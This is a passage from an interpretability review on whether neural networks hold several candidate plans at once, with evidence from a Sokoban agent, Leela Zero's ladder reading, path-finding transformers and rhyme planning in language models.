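To test whether the agent depends on the 59 path channels, the researchers erased what these channels carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute their values from the current board. This cut the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also did this to a random 37 of the path channels, which cut it by 41.3%. The agent therefore relies on a plan that it keeps from step to step.

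They then edited the box and agent channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 88.1% of 10,000 moves from standard levels, compared with 82.5% for their earlier box probe. They attribute the gap to probes also putting weight on channels that only correlate with the plan.

Both results would look the same if the network only ever held one route per box. Path channels are better for finding rival routes because each direction has its own channels. On a square where the probe has to choose between "down" and "right", the box-down and box-right channels can both be strongly active.

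### How a route grows and how it disappears

One channel influences another through a kernel, a 3 by 3 block of weights. Because the path channels have a clear meaning, Taufeeque and colleagues could read the kernels between them almost as rules. A route forms in roughly these stages:

1. The part of the network that reads the board writes short stubs next to boxes and targets.
2. Kernels extend each stub by one square per update, forward from boxes and backward from targets. If the box-right channel is strong on one square, a kernel strengthens it on the next square to the right.
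3. Other kernels carry a route around a corner, from the box-down channel into the box-right channel, for example. Their weights are smaller, so a route tends to continue straight ahead until something stops it.
4. Walls, and the squares where a route should end, contribute negative values, which keep the route from growing further.

The same kernels also pass negative values along a route, which prunes routes that fail. The researchers traced this on one 20 by 20 level, much larger than any in training. A route growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could go straight on or turn. The straight kernels are stronger, so it went straight, hit a wall, turned and hit a second wall. The negative value at the second wall then spread back square by square and weakened the straight direction at the junction. The route could then grow in the other direction, and it eventually connected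 to the box. When the researchers forced the values around the second wall to be positive, the network kept the failed route and drew it through the wall.

A larger test of the same mechanism used cases from 512 levels in which part of a route faded by more than half in one step after a neighboring square turned negative. Making the neighbor positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves and in 48.9% for channels that store imminent ones.

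The network had two possible directions at the junction but developed only one. The alternative grew after the failed route had weakened, so by the earlier distinctions these are successive lines. A network that works this way can drop a bad route and find a better one without comparing the two.

### The winner-takes-all step

The short-term channels, which hold moves up to about ten steps away, also inhibit each other. On each square, each box channel supports itself and subtracts from the channels for the other directions. An S-shaped function then squeezes the results toward zero or one, so the strongest direction grows and the others fade. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

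A simplified version has one number per direction, *d* for down and *r* for right, which change at every tick according to

d′ = σ(4(d − r)) and r′ = σ(4(r − d)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The factor 4 is arbitrary and doesn't come from the network. The table follows two starting points.

| Tick | Near tie: down | Near tie: right | Clear favorite: down | Clear favorite: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
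| 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

While the gap between the two directions' values is small, it roughly doubles at every tick. With a threshold of 0.2 for counting a direction as present, both directions are present through tick 4 in the near tie but only through tick 1 when there is a clear favorite. An exact tie would never resolve in this model. In the real network, the box-down channel supports itself slightly more strongly than the box-right channel does, which breaks such ties.

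The case that Taufeeque and colleagues trace is a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. If one counts ticks from the start of the level, with three ticks per step, it develops as follows:

- At tick 2, both routes are visible. On the box's own square, the box-down and box-right channels have similar values.
- From tick 2 to tick 8, the kernels extend the segments from the box and from the target, carry them around the corners and stop them at the target.
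- At tick 6, the winner-takes-all step settles the box's square in favor of down. The choice then spreads along the route and stabilizes it.

The agent acts after every third tick, so it made its first move while both routes were still there. For about four ticks, it held two routes for the same box in the same state, each with its continuation, which meets the definition of parallel lines. Averaging can't have produced this result, because it comes from one level read at single ticks.

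The researchers then removed the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active. This is strong evidence that the mutual inhibition eliminates the losing route, at least in that level. They also trained four more agents from different random starting points, and most developed the same pattern of weights. In the original agent, the pattern was complete after 19 million of 2 billion training steps, so it learned to suppress rival routes very early.

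### Which route wins

In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two routes for the same box into the agent's starting state. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each lacked its last two squares. Both grew until they reached the target. The longer route had stronger values when it arrived, and it remained while the shorter one disappeared. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, the shorter one remained instead.

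The result suggests that the path channels do not record how long a route is. The agent normally chooses short routes because they connect first. Once a route has connected, its values strengthen and it suppresses the other routes growing for that box. A longer rival therefore often disappears before it is complete, so in ordinary levels the state may more often contain one finished route and a few fragments than two full routes.

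The experiment is also the kind of positive control missing for Leela. It shows that the state can hold two nearly finished rival routes and that the network keeps extending both. But the researchers put the routes there, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent produces such a pair on its own.

### Routes that cross

In the level with two equally good routes, the routes share only the box's square and the target, so a reader can tell them apart by following the arrows from the box. This fails when rival routes cross, because a direction stored on a square does not show which route it belongs to.

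For example, a small grid has columns a to d from left to right and rows 1 to 4 from top to bottom, with a box on a1 and free targets on d2 and b4. One route takes the box down to a2 and then right to d2. The other takes it right to b1 and then down to b4, crossing the first route on b2.

| Square | Route to d2 | Route to b4 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | down | right |
| a2 | right | |
| b1 | | down |
| b2 | right | down |
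| b3 | | down |
| c2 | right | |

If the state holds both routes, the box-right channel is strong on a1, a2, b2 and c2, and the box-down channel is strong on a1, b1, b2 and b3. Two other routes would together produce the same values. One goes down, right to b2 and then down to b4, and the other goes right, down to b2 and then right to d2. The channel values are therefore not enough to determine which pair the network has worked out.

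Suppose the network finds that pushing a box right from c2 would block another box, and a negative value spreads back from there. It weakens "right" on b2, then spreads toward both a2 and b1, so it weakens the routes through both squares. This may do little harm in Sokoban, because what can happen to a box on b2 usually depends little on how it got there. It would matter more in chess. For example, a rook check on a8 isn't possible after the bishop capture in the rook position.

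The winner-takes-all step removes the ambiguity by leaving one direction on each square. However, it acts on each square separately, so a1 and b2 could both settle on "down". The box would then go down, right and down to b4, which is neither of the two routes the network started with. Taufeeque and colleagues report no such case, and the supporting signals that run along a route should make it less likely. But such a case would be a clear sign that the network stores squares and directions rather than whole routes.

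### Two boxes on one square

Two boxes' routes can also cross. If one box has to move rightward through square b2 now and another has to move down through it later, the network needs both directions on b2, and winner-takes-all inhibition would delete one. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network keeps the later push in separate long-term channels, which predict moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead and are exempt from this inhibition.

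While the first box is still on its way, the short-term channel for "right" on b2 closes a gate, which stops "down" from passing from the long-term channel into the short-term one. Once the first box has moved on, the new view of the board erases the completed push, the gate opens, and "down" becomes the short-term direction. The probes for box push direction could not show this because their label covers only the next push off each square.

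The network thus tells the two boxes' pushes apart by time, but it has only two time ranges. If three boxes had to cross the same square in three directions, the two later pushes would both be in long-term channels, and the researchers describe no mechanism that would keep them in order. Timing also doesn't separate two rival routes for one box, because the box would reach the crossing at about the same time on either route.

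A rejected route could in principle survive in the long-term channels, where no other direction suppresses it. Taufeeque and colleagues' informal notes on individual channels contain two hints of something similar. They describe one long-term channel as marking future positions and write that it "seems to have alternate paths as well". Removing it led to slightly longer solutions on some levels. They describe a second channel as marking all possible paths to targets, and suspect that it takes part in a search at the start of a level. Both channels combine several directions, so they show even less clearly than the direction channels which square belongs to which route. The researchers did not test these descriptions further.

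### How long rival routes coexist

Taufeeque and colleagues report timing for only one case in which the agent produced the rival routes itself. On the level with two equally good routes, both were present from tick 2 until the box's square settled at tick 6, though traces of the losing route may have lasted longer on squares further from the box. The researchers designed the routes to be equal, and in a winner-takes-all process a near tie should last longest, so the overlap could last only a tick or two when one route is clearly better. Long routes could overlap for longer because routes grow slowly. On the 20 by 20 level, they had extended only 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps, so two long routes could grow side by side for a dozen ticks before either connected.

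Bush and colleagues' examples of routes replacing each other and their intervention results also come from handcrafted levels. So do the ablation of the winner-takes-all kernels, the detailed backtracking case and the experiment with the two unfinished routes. On standard levels, researchers have measured how well the state predicts future pushes, how much the agent depends on the path channels, how reliably editing those channels changes a move and how often negative values erase part of a route. These measurements do not show how many boxes ever have two routes at once.

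With path channels, the count would be fairly simple. A researcher could run the agent on several thousand standard levels, read the short-term box channels on each box's own square at every tick, and record how often and for how long two directions are strong together. She would also have to follow both directions for a few squares, since a strong value on the box's square alone might not be part of a longer route. The result would depend on the threshold for a strong value, so she would need to calibrate that threshold, for example on states into which she had written two routes herself.

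## Go ladders and path-finding transformers

In one Sokoban level with two equally good routes for a box, the agent's state held both for about four ticks. Researchers have also studied a network that plays Go and small transformers that find paths through trees and graphs. None of these studies was designed to test whether a network holds competing plans at once, though some path-finding results are relevant.

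### Ladders

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19 by 19 grid. The empty points next to a group of connected stones are its liberties, and a player captures a group by filling its last liberty. In a ladder, the attacker reduces a group to one liberty. The defender extends the group by playing there, which gives it two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. As this repeats, the stones form a staircase that runs diagonally across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the whole group. But if the defender already has a stone on the staircase's path, called a ladder breaker, the group connects to it and escapes.

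A ladder is a long sequence of moves in which the defender has only one sensible reply at each step. Reading one to the end can mean looking about 60 moves ahead, according to xela's forum post *How LZ reads out ladders*. The attacker has to know the result before starting, even if the stone that decides it is on the far side of the board.

### How Leela Zero judges a ladder

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) studied the network of Leela Zero, a Go program separate from the chess network called Leela in the earlier sections. The network has 40 layers with 256 channels each, and every channel is a map of the board. Du chose it over KataGo, a stronger program, because KataGo's input includes hand-made information about ladders.

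Du built 50 pairs of boards on which Black can continue a ladder, with a breaker on only one board in each pair. The network gave the ladder move an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, averaged on the log scale. Du then ran the network on the boards without a breaker, replacing the values of channel 118 in the first five layers with those from the matching board with a breaker. Patching this one channel closed 79.9% of the gap in log probability, equivalent to a fall from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel closed 15.7%. The values of channel 118 on the two boards diverge within the first five layers, about as early as information about the breaker can reach the ladder.

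This is good evidence that the network's evaluation of a ladder passes through one early channel, but weak evidence that the network follows the ladder move by move. When Du moved one black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, channel 118 stayed almost the same. It therefore seems to detect whether a stone stands on the relevant diagonal, even when there is no ladder. A network could use this signal to evaluate a very long line without representing any of the moves in it.

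The network also judged ladders much less accurately if they started out shorter or longer than the two lengths in the dataset. Du suspects that long ladders are too rare in the training games. The poor accuracy on longer ladders fits a learned pattern better than calculation, since a ladder that starts out longer leaves fewer moves to calculate. But Du did not look for the ladder's intermediate moves in the activations, and most of the process that produces channel 118 remains unexplained.

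The same study contains some evidence that the network scores candidate first moves. Du used a version of the logit lens to read out moves after each layer. In the two positions shown, the moves that the network finally rated highest already stood out at layer 10. Channel 166 resembles the final move probabilities and, from the first layer on, is active only on empty points, so it looks like a running score for every available move. As Sandmann and colleagues note, Du measured only how far each layer's output diverged from the final one. Du did not follow individual candidates from layer to layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did in chess.

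### Two ladders on one board

An attacker can sometimes choose between two moves that start ladders in different directions. The two ladders are then rival lines.

Leela Zero has a separate mechanism for each of the four diagonal directions, because a convolutional network has to learn every orientation separately. Du examined ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Two collaborators found that each of the other directions appears to have its own breaker channel, also early in the network and with a large effect. Since the channels are separate and the one Du examined responds even when there is no ladder, the network probably holds the outcomes for several directions at once. But each of Du's boards contained only one ladder, so the study did not test this.

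A direct test would use boards with two possible ladders and place breakers to block neither, either one or both. If both channels had the right values on the same board, and patching one changed only the move that starts its own ladder, the network would be holding both outcomes. That would still be closer to scoring first moves than to holding parallel lines, since each outcome is a single judgment about a ladder. Evidence for parallel lines would require showing that the activations also contain moves from the middle of each ladder.

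No later study of KataGo or any other Go network appears to examine the continuations of two candidate moves in the same position.

### Finding a path through a tree

In path-finding tasks, a candidate is a step from the current node to a connected one, and a line is a path that begins with that step. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters on trees of 16 nodes, where each node has at most two children. The input lists the parent-to-child connections, then the goal, which is always a node without children, and then the root. The network must output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. It got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had not seen in training.

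The network finds the path by working upward from the goal. This involves no choices because every node has only one parent, whereas working down from the root would require a choice at every fork. The first layer copies each parent's label to its child's position, and copies the goal to the final position, where the network will output the next node. In each later layer, an attention head finds the parent of the node reached so far and adds it to the path. Six layers can therefore climb at most five steps.

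To test this, the researchers replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. On paths of up to five steps, the network did almost as well as before. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) makes a similar point about transformers that write out their steps. To find the path from root to goal, they first have to find the path from goal to root and then reverse it.

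For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time, using positions in the input whose own content it no longer needs, such as the separators between connections. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. The last layers then join the climbs that overlap.

### A small tree

Suppose a tree has a root A with two branches, A → E → B → C → G and A → D → F → H, and the goal is G. A smaller network of the same kind can climb only two steps before it joins its paths. It is at A and has to choose between E and D.

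| Position in the input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Stored path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final position | G | C | B | B → C → G |
| Register 1 | B | E | A | A → E → B |
| Register 2 | F | D | A | A → D → F |

The climb from the goal stopped at B, so in layer 4 the network searches for a stored path that ends there. It finds one in register 1 and joins the two into A → E → B → C → G, which makes E the next step. The path in register 2 shares no node with the climb, and the network does not use it.

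A → E → B and B → C → G are parts of one plan, because they are consecutive stretches of the same path. A → E → B and A → D → F look more like rival lines, since they leave the current node by different first steps. Both are present in the same layer, and because each has its own position, the network also encodes which nodes belong together.

The real network very likely stores unused paths like A → D → F. The registers come before the goal in the input, and each position can receive information only from earlier ones, so the network has to start these climbs without knowing the goal. A register at a given position usually starts from the same node in every tree, and some of these nodes will be on the wrong branch. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a probe to read the paths in the registers after layer 4, which reached an F1 score of 92.8%. They took its labels from the attention patterns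 rather than the solution, so the probe could also learn to read paths the network does not take.

There is no evidence that these paths compete. A tree has only one path to the goal, so the network, unlike the Sokoban agent, never has to choose between two good routes. Brinkmann and colleagues also found that replacing the register activations with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four steps, almost none at five, and a clear effect on longer ones. The registers therefore matter for long paths, but the result doesn't show whether a stored path through the wrong child affects the choice. Replacing only the registers that hold such a path would test this. If the probability of the right child stayed the same, the wrong path would be a by-product of starting to compute paths before the goal is known.

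### Scores for both children

The network also has a fallback for goals that are too far away, in which its last two layers favor children of the current node that have children of their own. Every connection that doesn't start at the current node lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent. Nodes already on the path also lose some of their score.

If each change counts as one point, E and D each gain a point in the small tree, because E is the parent of B and D is the parent of F. B, C and F each gain one point and lose one, while G and H only lose. E and D therefore tie for first. This is a clear example of scored first moves, because the score reflects only whether a continuation exists.

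A probe for the children of the current node, applied at the final position, had an F1 score of zero after the fourth layer, 47.9% after the fifth and 98.2% after the sixth. The sixth layer is the last, so its score shows little more than the output probabilities do.

### Graphs with several paths

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, point out that search is largely unnecessary in trees because at most one path connects any two nodes. In other graphs, branches can rejoin, so several paths may lead to the same goal.

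*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small transformers on such graphs and proposed a broader version of the joining step. In this account, each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets, so they can double in size with every layer. In the small tree, E's position would end up with B, C and G, and D's with F and H. The same layer would then store the consequences of both candidates, although as unordered sets.

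The evidence for this mostly concerns the correct path. The analysis counts an input as explained if merging operations link every node between the start and the goal to the output. It discards operations that don't contribute to the output. The network probably builds sets for the rejected branches too, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, but the analysis doesn't check this.

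Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, provide more direct evidence. Their two-layer transformer has to decide which of two nodes can be reached from a starting node. Before it answers, it runs several times and receives its own output vector as the next input, without turning it into a word first. They prove that with suitable weights, the vector after c runs is

t_c = (1 / √|V_c|) · Σ u_v,

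where V_c is the set of nodes reachable within c steps, |V_c| is the number of nodes in it, u_v is the vector for node v, and the sum runs over all nodes in V_c. In the small tree, the vector after two runs would be (u_A + u_E + u_D + u_B + u_F) / √5. It contains both branches, but nothing in it records that B belongs with E and F with D. The network would have to recover that from the connections listed in the input.

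The network they trained behaves roughly like this. The table shows its average attention to connections that start from different kinds of node. Frontier nodes are exactly as many steps from the start as the network has reached.

| Connections | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From nodes not yet reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| From all frontier nodes | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
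| From frontier nodes, on the solution path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

At step 1, connections on the solution path get only slightly more attention than the average connection from the start, so the network seems to follow several branches at once. By step 4, most of the attention to the frontier goes to the solution path. A version trained on randomly chosen frontier nodes developed a similar preference, so this narrowing may not come from the original training, which showed the network the solution's nodes step by step.

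The averaging problem applies to these figures too, particularly from step 2 onward, where the standard deviations for all frontier nodes are about as large as the averages or larger. The evidence that the network holds several branches at once is strongest at step 1. Testing this for later steps would require counting the branches still present in the vector for each graph.

More layers could let such a search look much further ahead. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can choose its next step by looking 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is two steps for three layers and nine for six. Their result shows that suitable weights exist, but their proof that training can find such weights covers only two layers.

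A network can also solve a path task without representing the path. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studied transformers that have to find a reward in grid worlds and tree-shaped mazes. The researchers blocked attention from the current position to the states on the way to the reward, one state at a time, and concluded that the network does not rely on planning a path.

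## Several continuations inside a language model

A language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each possible next word is a candidate, and the words that would follow it form its line. Candidates that aren't picked never enter the text, but each new run can use the activations at earlier positions, so a model could store a plan there for words it has not written yet.

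### Why the list of next words is not enough

Suppose a model is given "Someone who handles financial records is" and assigns 60% probability to "an" and 35% to "a". The first could lead to "an accountant" and the second to "a bookkeeper". A hundred sampled answers would probably include both phrases, but that wouldn't show that the model represented both at once. Each answer comes from a separate run, and the model might compute "bookkeeper" only after the sampling program has picked "a". Or "a" might get its 35% because it is the more common article.

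*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tests five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun that comes later. The two smallest models always chose "a". On a similar task, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out how many dogs were left but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". They assigned a probability to each verb without properly using the number that would follow.

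The largest model usually got "an" right. Features for the noun, such as "accountant", were active before it wrote the article, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely. Doing this in prompts where "a" was correct had almost no effect. "An" therefore seems to depend on the planned noun, while "a" is more of a default. So a split of 60% and 35% could come from one continuation that the model has worked out and one that it hasn't, as with the two captures in the rook position.

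### Probes for later words

Most early attempts to look beyond the next word used probes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) summarizes several. Pal and colleagues (2023) predicted words a few tokens ahead from the activations at a single position, which worked only in some layers. Wu and colleagues (2024) found little information about later tokens in small models and a modest amount in larger ones. Pochinkov and colleagues (2024) found that the activations at a break between paragraphs carry information about the topic of the next paragraph. These probes are trained on the text that followed, so, like the probes discussed earlier, they can miss a continuation that the model rejected.

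In ordinary text, a language model may hold little information about what comes more than a few words ahead. *Where's the Plan?* reports that linear probes become steadily less accurate the further ahead they predict. Eight tokens ahead, they do no better than a baseline based only on how common each token is.

In rhyming couplets, the last word of the second line comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predict that word much better than they predict the eighth token ahead in ordinary text. The first line restricts the word long before the model writes it, so preparing for it early can help.

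### "Rabbit" and "habit"

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second line. The researchers broke its computation down into features that are easier to interpret. Nainani and colleagues recount that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

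The researchers then changed these features and let the model write the line again. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This line drops "like a starving", so its structure differs as well as its last word. When the researchers injected a feature for "green", the model ended its line with "green", even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

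The line can end in only one of the two words, so "rabbit" and "habit" are competing options. Both features were active at the same position in a single prompt, so the averaging problem doesn't arise either. This is some of the clearest evidence that a language model can represent two competing options at once.

However, the options are endings, not full lines. None of these results show that the activations at the line break contained "like a starving" and "a powerful" as well as the two final words. The model may have worked out the words in between only as it wrote them, using whichever ending was stronger. In that case, it would have held more than scored first moves, because the represented words lie several steps ahead, but less than parallel lines.

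The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the model still needed a rhyme for "grab it" and could have come up with "habit" only after "rabbit" was suppressed. The evidence that "habit" was there beforehand is that its own feature was active. One could test whether that feature was competing with "rabbit" by suppressing only "habit" and checking whether the comparison with "like" became more likely relative to a third way of continuing the line. The "green" experiment shows that the activations at the line break can determine the ending, but not that the model considers several endings on its own, because the researchers put "green" there, much as others wrote two routes into the Sokoban agent's state.

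Maar and colleagues also point out that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one model. Its weights are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments.

### A test for planning

Nainani and colleagues define planning in a way that applies to any text. They use features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it meets two conditions:

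- *Future-token encoding:* if one passes the feature's direction through the model's output stage, the later token is among the highest-scoring tokens.
- *Precursor influence:* if one subtracts the feature at an earlier position and lets the model continue from there, the next token changes, at least one token on the way to the later token changes, and the later token disappears from the output.

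If a feature meets the first condition but only matters just before the model writes the token, they call the case improvisation. They don't classify cases where the token was already in the prompt or where the intervention made the model write nonsense.

Haiku's couplet illustrates the second condition. With "rabbit" suppressed, the line still starts with "His hunger was", so the first token to change is the fourth word, where "a" replaces "like".

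Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model, completed the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both conditions. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word. Other features responded to sounds in the first line and to phrases expressing compulsion, such as "had to grab", and together these seem to have produced the rhyme.

The same model does appear to plan in some programming tasks. Of 60 short problems that its instruction-tuned version solves, the test classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation and left the rest unclassified. One problem is to compute the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. When the model was about to write the first parenthesis of this formula, a feature already promoted the "2" in (n + 2). Suppressing that feature made the model write a recursive function instead, which failed the problem's tests.

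The base model, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. Nainani and colleagues attribute one of the failures to competing plans. On the tetrahedral problem, the base model had planning features for both "2" and a minus sign, and wrote the wrong formula 1 + 2(n − 1). When they suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula.

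The "2" and minus-sign features could both be parts of one bad plan, since the wrong formula contains both symbols, even though this looks like a case of two competing plans. To show that the features belonged to different formulas, one would have to suppress the "2" features in the base model and find that the correct formula became less likely while the wrong one did not. Suppressing the minus sign led to the correct formula, but that doesn't settle the question, for the same reason that the switch to "habit" doesn't.

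The definition is also badly suited to finding rejected alternatives, because the later token has to appear in the text the model wrote. The "habit" feature in Haiku's original couplet would not count as planning, even if it strongly influenced the line.

### Rhymes in open models

Later researchers tested whether open models prepare their rhymes in advance and how this depends on model size. Their answers differ, partly because they count different things as planning.

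Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference between a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with one sound and at the end of lines that rhyme with another. Then they added 1.5 times that difference to the activations at a single token while the model read a new first line. Without this change, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it toward the "-ight" sound, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

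In most of the models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without the intervention. The exceptions were the models that rhymed worst to begin with.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words before a rhyme lead up to it. They gave each model only the second line of a couplet, with the last word removed, and had it fill in that word. All the models produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance, and they conclude that even models with one billion parameters plan. However, the line's subject could also have raised the results above chance, since a line about birds and joy suggests "sing" even if the writer never prepared for that rhyme.

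*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses a stricter test on Qwen-3 models, suppressing the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosting those for a different sound. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, this produced the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets and also changed the words before the rhyme. Without the intervention, the largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time.

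The researchers tested whether the changed words made the new rhyme easier to reach. They gave the model the original and changed versions of the second line, each without its last word, and kept pushing it toward the new sound. It produced the new rhyme about equally often after both, so the changed words didn't measurably help.

The larger Qwen-3 models seem to handle the rhyme late. They start the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that detect an approaching line ending make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it finds the sound it has to match. A model that works this way doesn't need to represent any ending while it writes the rest of the line.

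*Where's the Plan?* tests where a model reads the rhyme from. It patches in activations from a run on a first line with a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, only patching the last word changed the rhyme, although probes could also read the rhyme at the line break. Gemma-3-27B was the only model that relied on the line break, as Haiku seems to. In Gemma, from around layer 30, patching the last word stopped working and patching the line break started to work. This worked best at layer 33, where it produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. That figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

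Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 account for most of the effect. Together, they carried enough information from the last word to the line break to produce the new rhyme 57% of the time. Patching any one head in the relevant layers had no measurable effect.

These results are compatible with those of Maar and colleagues, who tried both positions in every model and kept the one where their intervention worked best. The end of the first line influences the rhyme in most models, but this can happen without the model preparing a particular word.

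A feature for the sound "-ight" fits "light", "night" and "bright" without representing any of them, so a rhyme sound is also not a set of rival endings. In the same way, a rule that captures are usually good fits both captures in the rook position. Qwen-3 even has separate features for a sound's vowel and final consonant. Finding rivals requires features for particular words, like those for "rabbit" and "habit". The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model has a few, such as one that promotes "night" before the model writes "in the night", but they appear in only a small minority of its couplets. The experiments that push a model from one sound to another can't show whether two such words ever compete.

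### Information about an unused path

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) look for alternatives that a model could have written but didn't. They call a model branch-aware if it keeps several plausible continuations available before it commits to one. To test this, they trained small transformers on a path-finding task, using the architecture of a small version of GPT-3.

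The prompt lists the connections of a graph in random order, and the model has to write a path from the start, always node 1, to the goal, always node 2. Every graph has two correct paths of equal length, which share only the start and the goal. It also has a decoy, a path of the same length that begins at the start but ends somewhere else. In a simplified example, the correct paths are 1, 11, 8, 2 and 1, 17, 13, 2, and the decoy is 1, 23, 7, 9. If the model writes the first path, the second is the unused one. The graphs also have extra branches so that the correct paths don't stand out.

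The measure compares how much the model's activations reveal about the unused path with how much they reveal about the decoy:

1. Run the trained model on the prompt and collect its activations at every position, from all layers except the last. In short graphs, this gives about 590,000 numbers per prompt.
2. Train a second network to compress these activations into one of 256 codes, from which it has to reconstruct them as well as it can.
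3. Give the paths codes as well, using another compression network that sorts them into 512 groups.
4. Keep the graphs that the model solved, and count how often each activation code occurs together with each code for the unused path.
5. Calculate the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one code reduces the uncertainty about the other.
6. Do the same for the decoy and divide the first result by the second.

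The mutual information between an activation code a and a path code b is

I = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))],

where p(a, b) is the share of graphs with both codes, p(a) and p(b) are the shares with each one, and the sum runs over all pairs of codes. If the two codes are independent, every logarithm is zero and so is I. A ratio of 1 means that the activations reveal no more about the unused correct path than about the decoy.

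The ratio can be high even when the activations reveal little. Suppose each path had only two equally likely codes, and the activation code let one guess the unused path's code correctly 64% of the time and the decoy's 55% of the time. The mutual information would be 0.057 bits for the unused path and 0.007 bits for the decoy, a ratio of about 8. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn against interpreting the absolute amounts, since these depend on the compression.

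They measured the ratio for paths of four nodes and of six nodes, counting the start and the goal. They also compared two ways of training. In next-token training, the model learns to predict only the next token. In multi-token training, it also has additional outputs that learn to predict later tokens, in this case two tokens ahead. Both models write one token at a time afterwards. The values are averages over several training runs, with standard deviations:

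| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 7.60 ± 0.78 | 92% | 1.45 ± 0.01 | 60% |
| Multi-token | 6.29 ± 0.17 | 88% | 1.82 ± 0.27 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1. Multi-token training had a lower ratio on short paths and a higher one on long paths, so it had no consistent effect. For both path lengths, the more accurate models had the higher ratio. This fits the suggestion by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues that models that solve the task more reliably also keep more information about alternatives. The evidence is weak because there are only two comparisons and one of the long-path values has a large spread.

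The drop from about 7 on short paths to below 2 on long ones is hard to interpret because the measurements differ. There are too many possible long paths to sort into codes, so the researchers calculated the mutual information with each intermediate node separately and took the average, which can miss information about how the nodes fit together. For the long paths, they also used only every third layer and left out the positions of the commas in the prompt. The short graphs had two decoys according to the appendix, although the main text mentions one. The lower ratios might come from a weaker representation of the unused path or from the change in method.

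### What else could raise the ratio

The unused path is part of the prompt, so the activations very likely contain some information about it. The decoy controls for this because its connections are in the prompt too. The researchers also kept the paths disjoint, so the unused path can't score well just because it shares nodes with the one the model wrote.

They tested their compression method separately on activations attached to pairs of artificial variables with known mutual information. The method ranked the cases correctly, even when 16 unrelated activations stood for the same value. This makes it less likely that the compression produced the ratios by accident, but it doesn't show what the model did with the information.

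Unlike the unused path, the decoy doesn't lead to the goal. In the example, the prompt contains the connections 8–2 and 13–2, so a model that only looked up the goal's neighbors would already have 13, one of the two intermediate nodes on the unused path. It would learn nothing comparable about the decoy, so the ratio would be above 1 even though the model had never connected 13 to 17 or 17 to the start.

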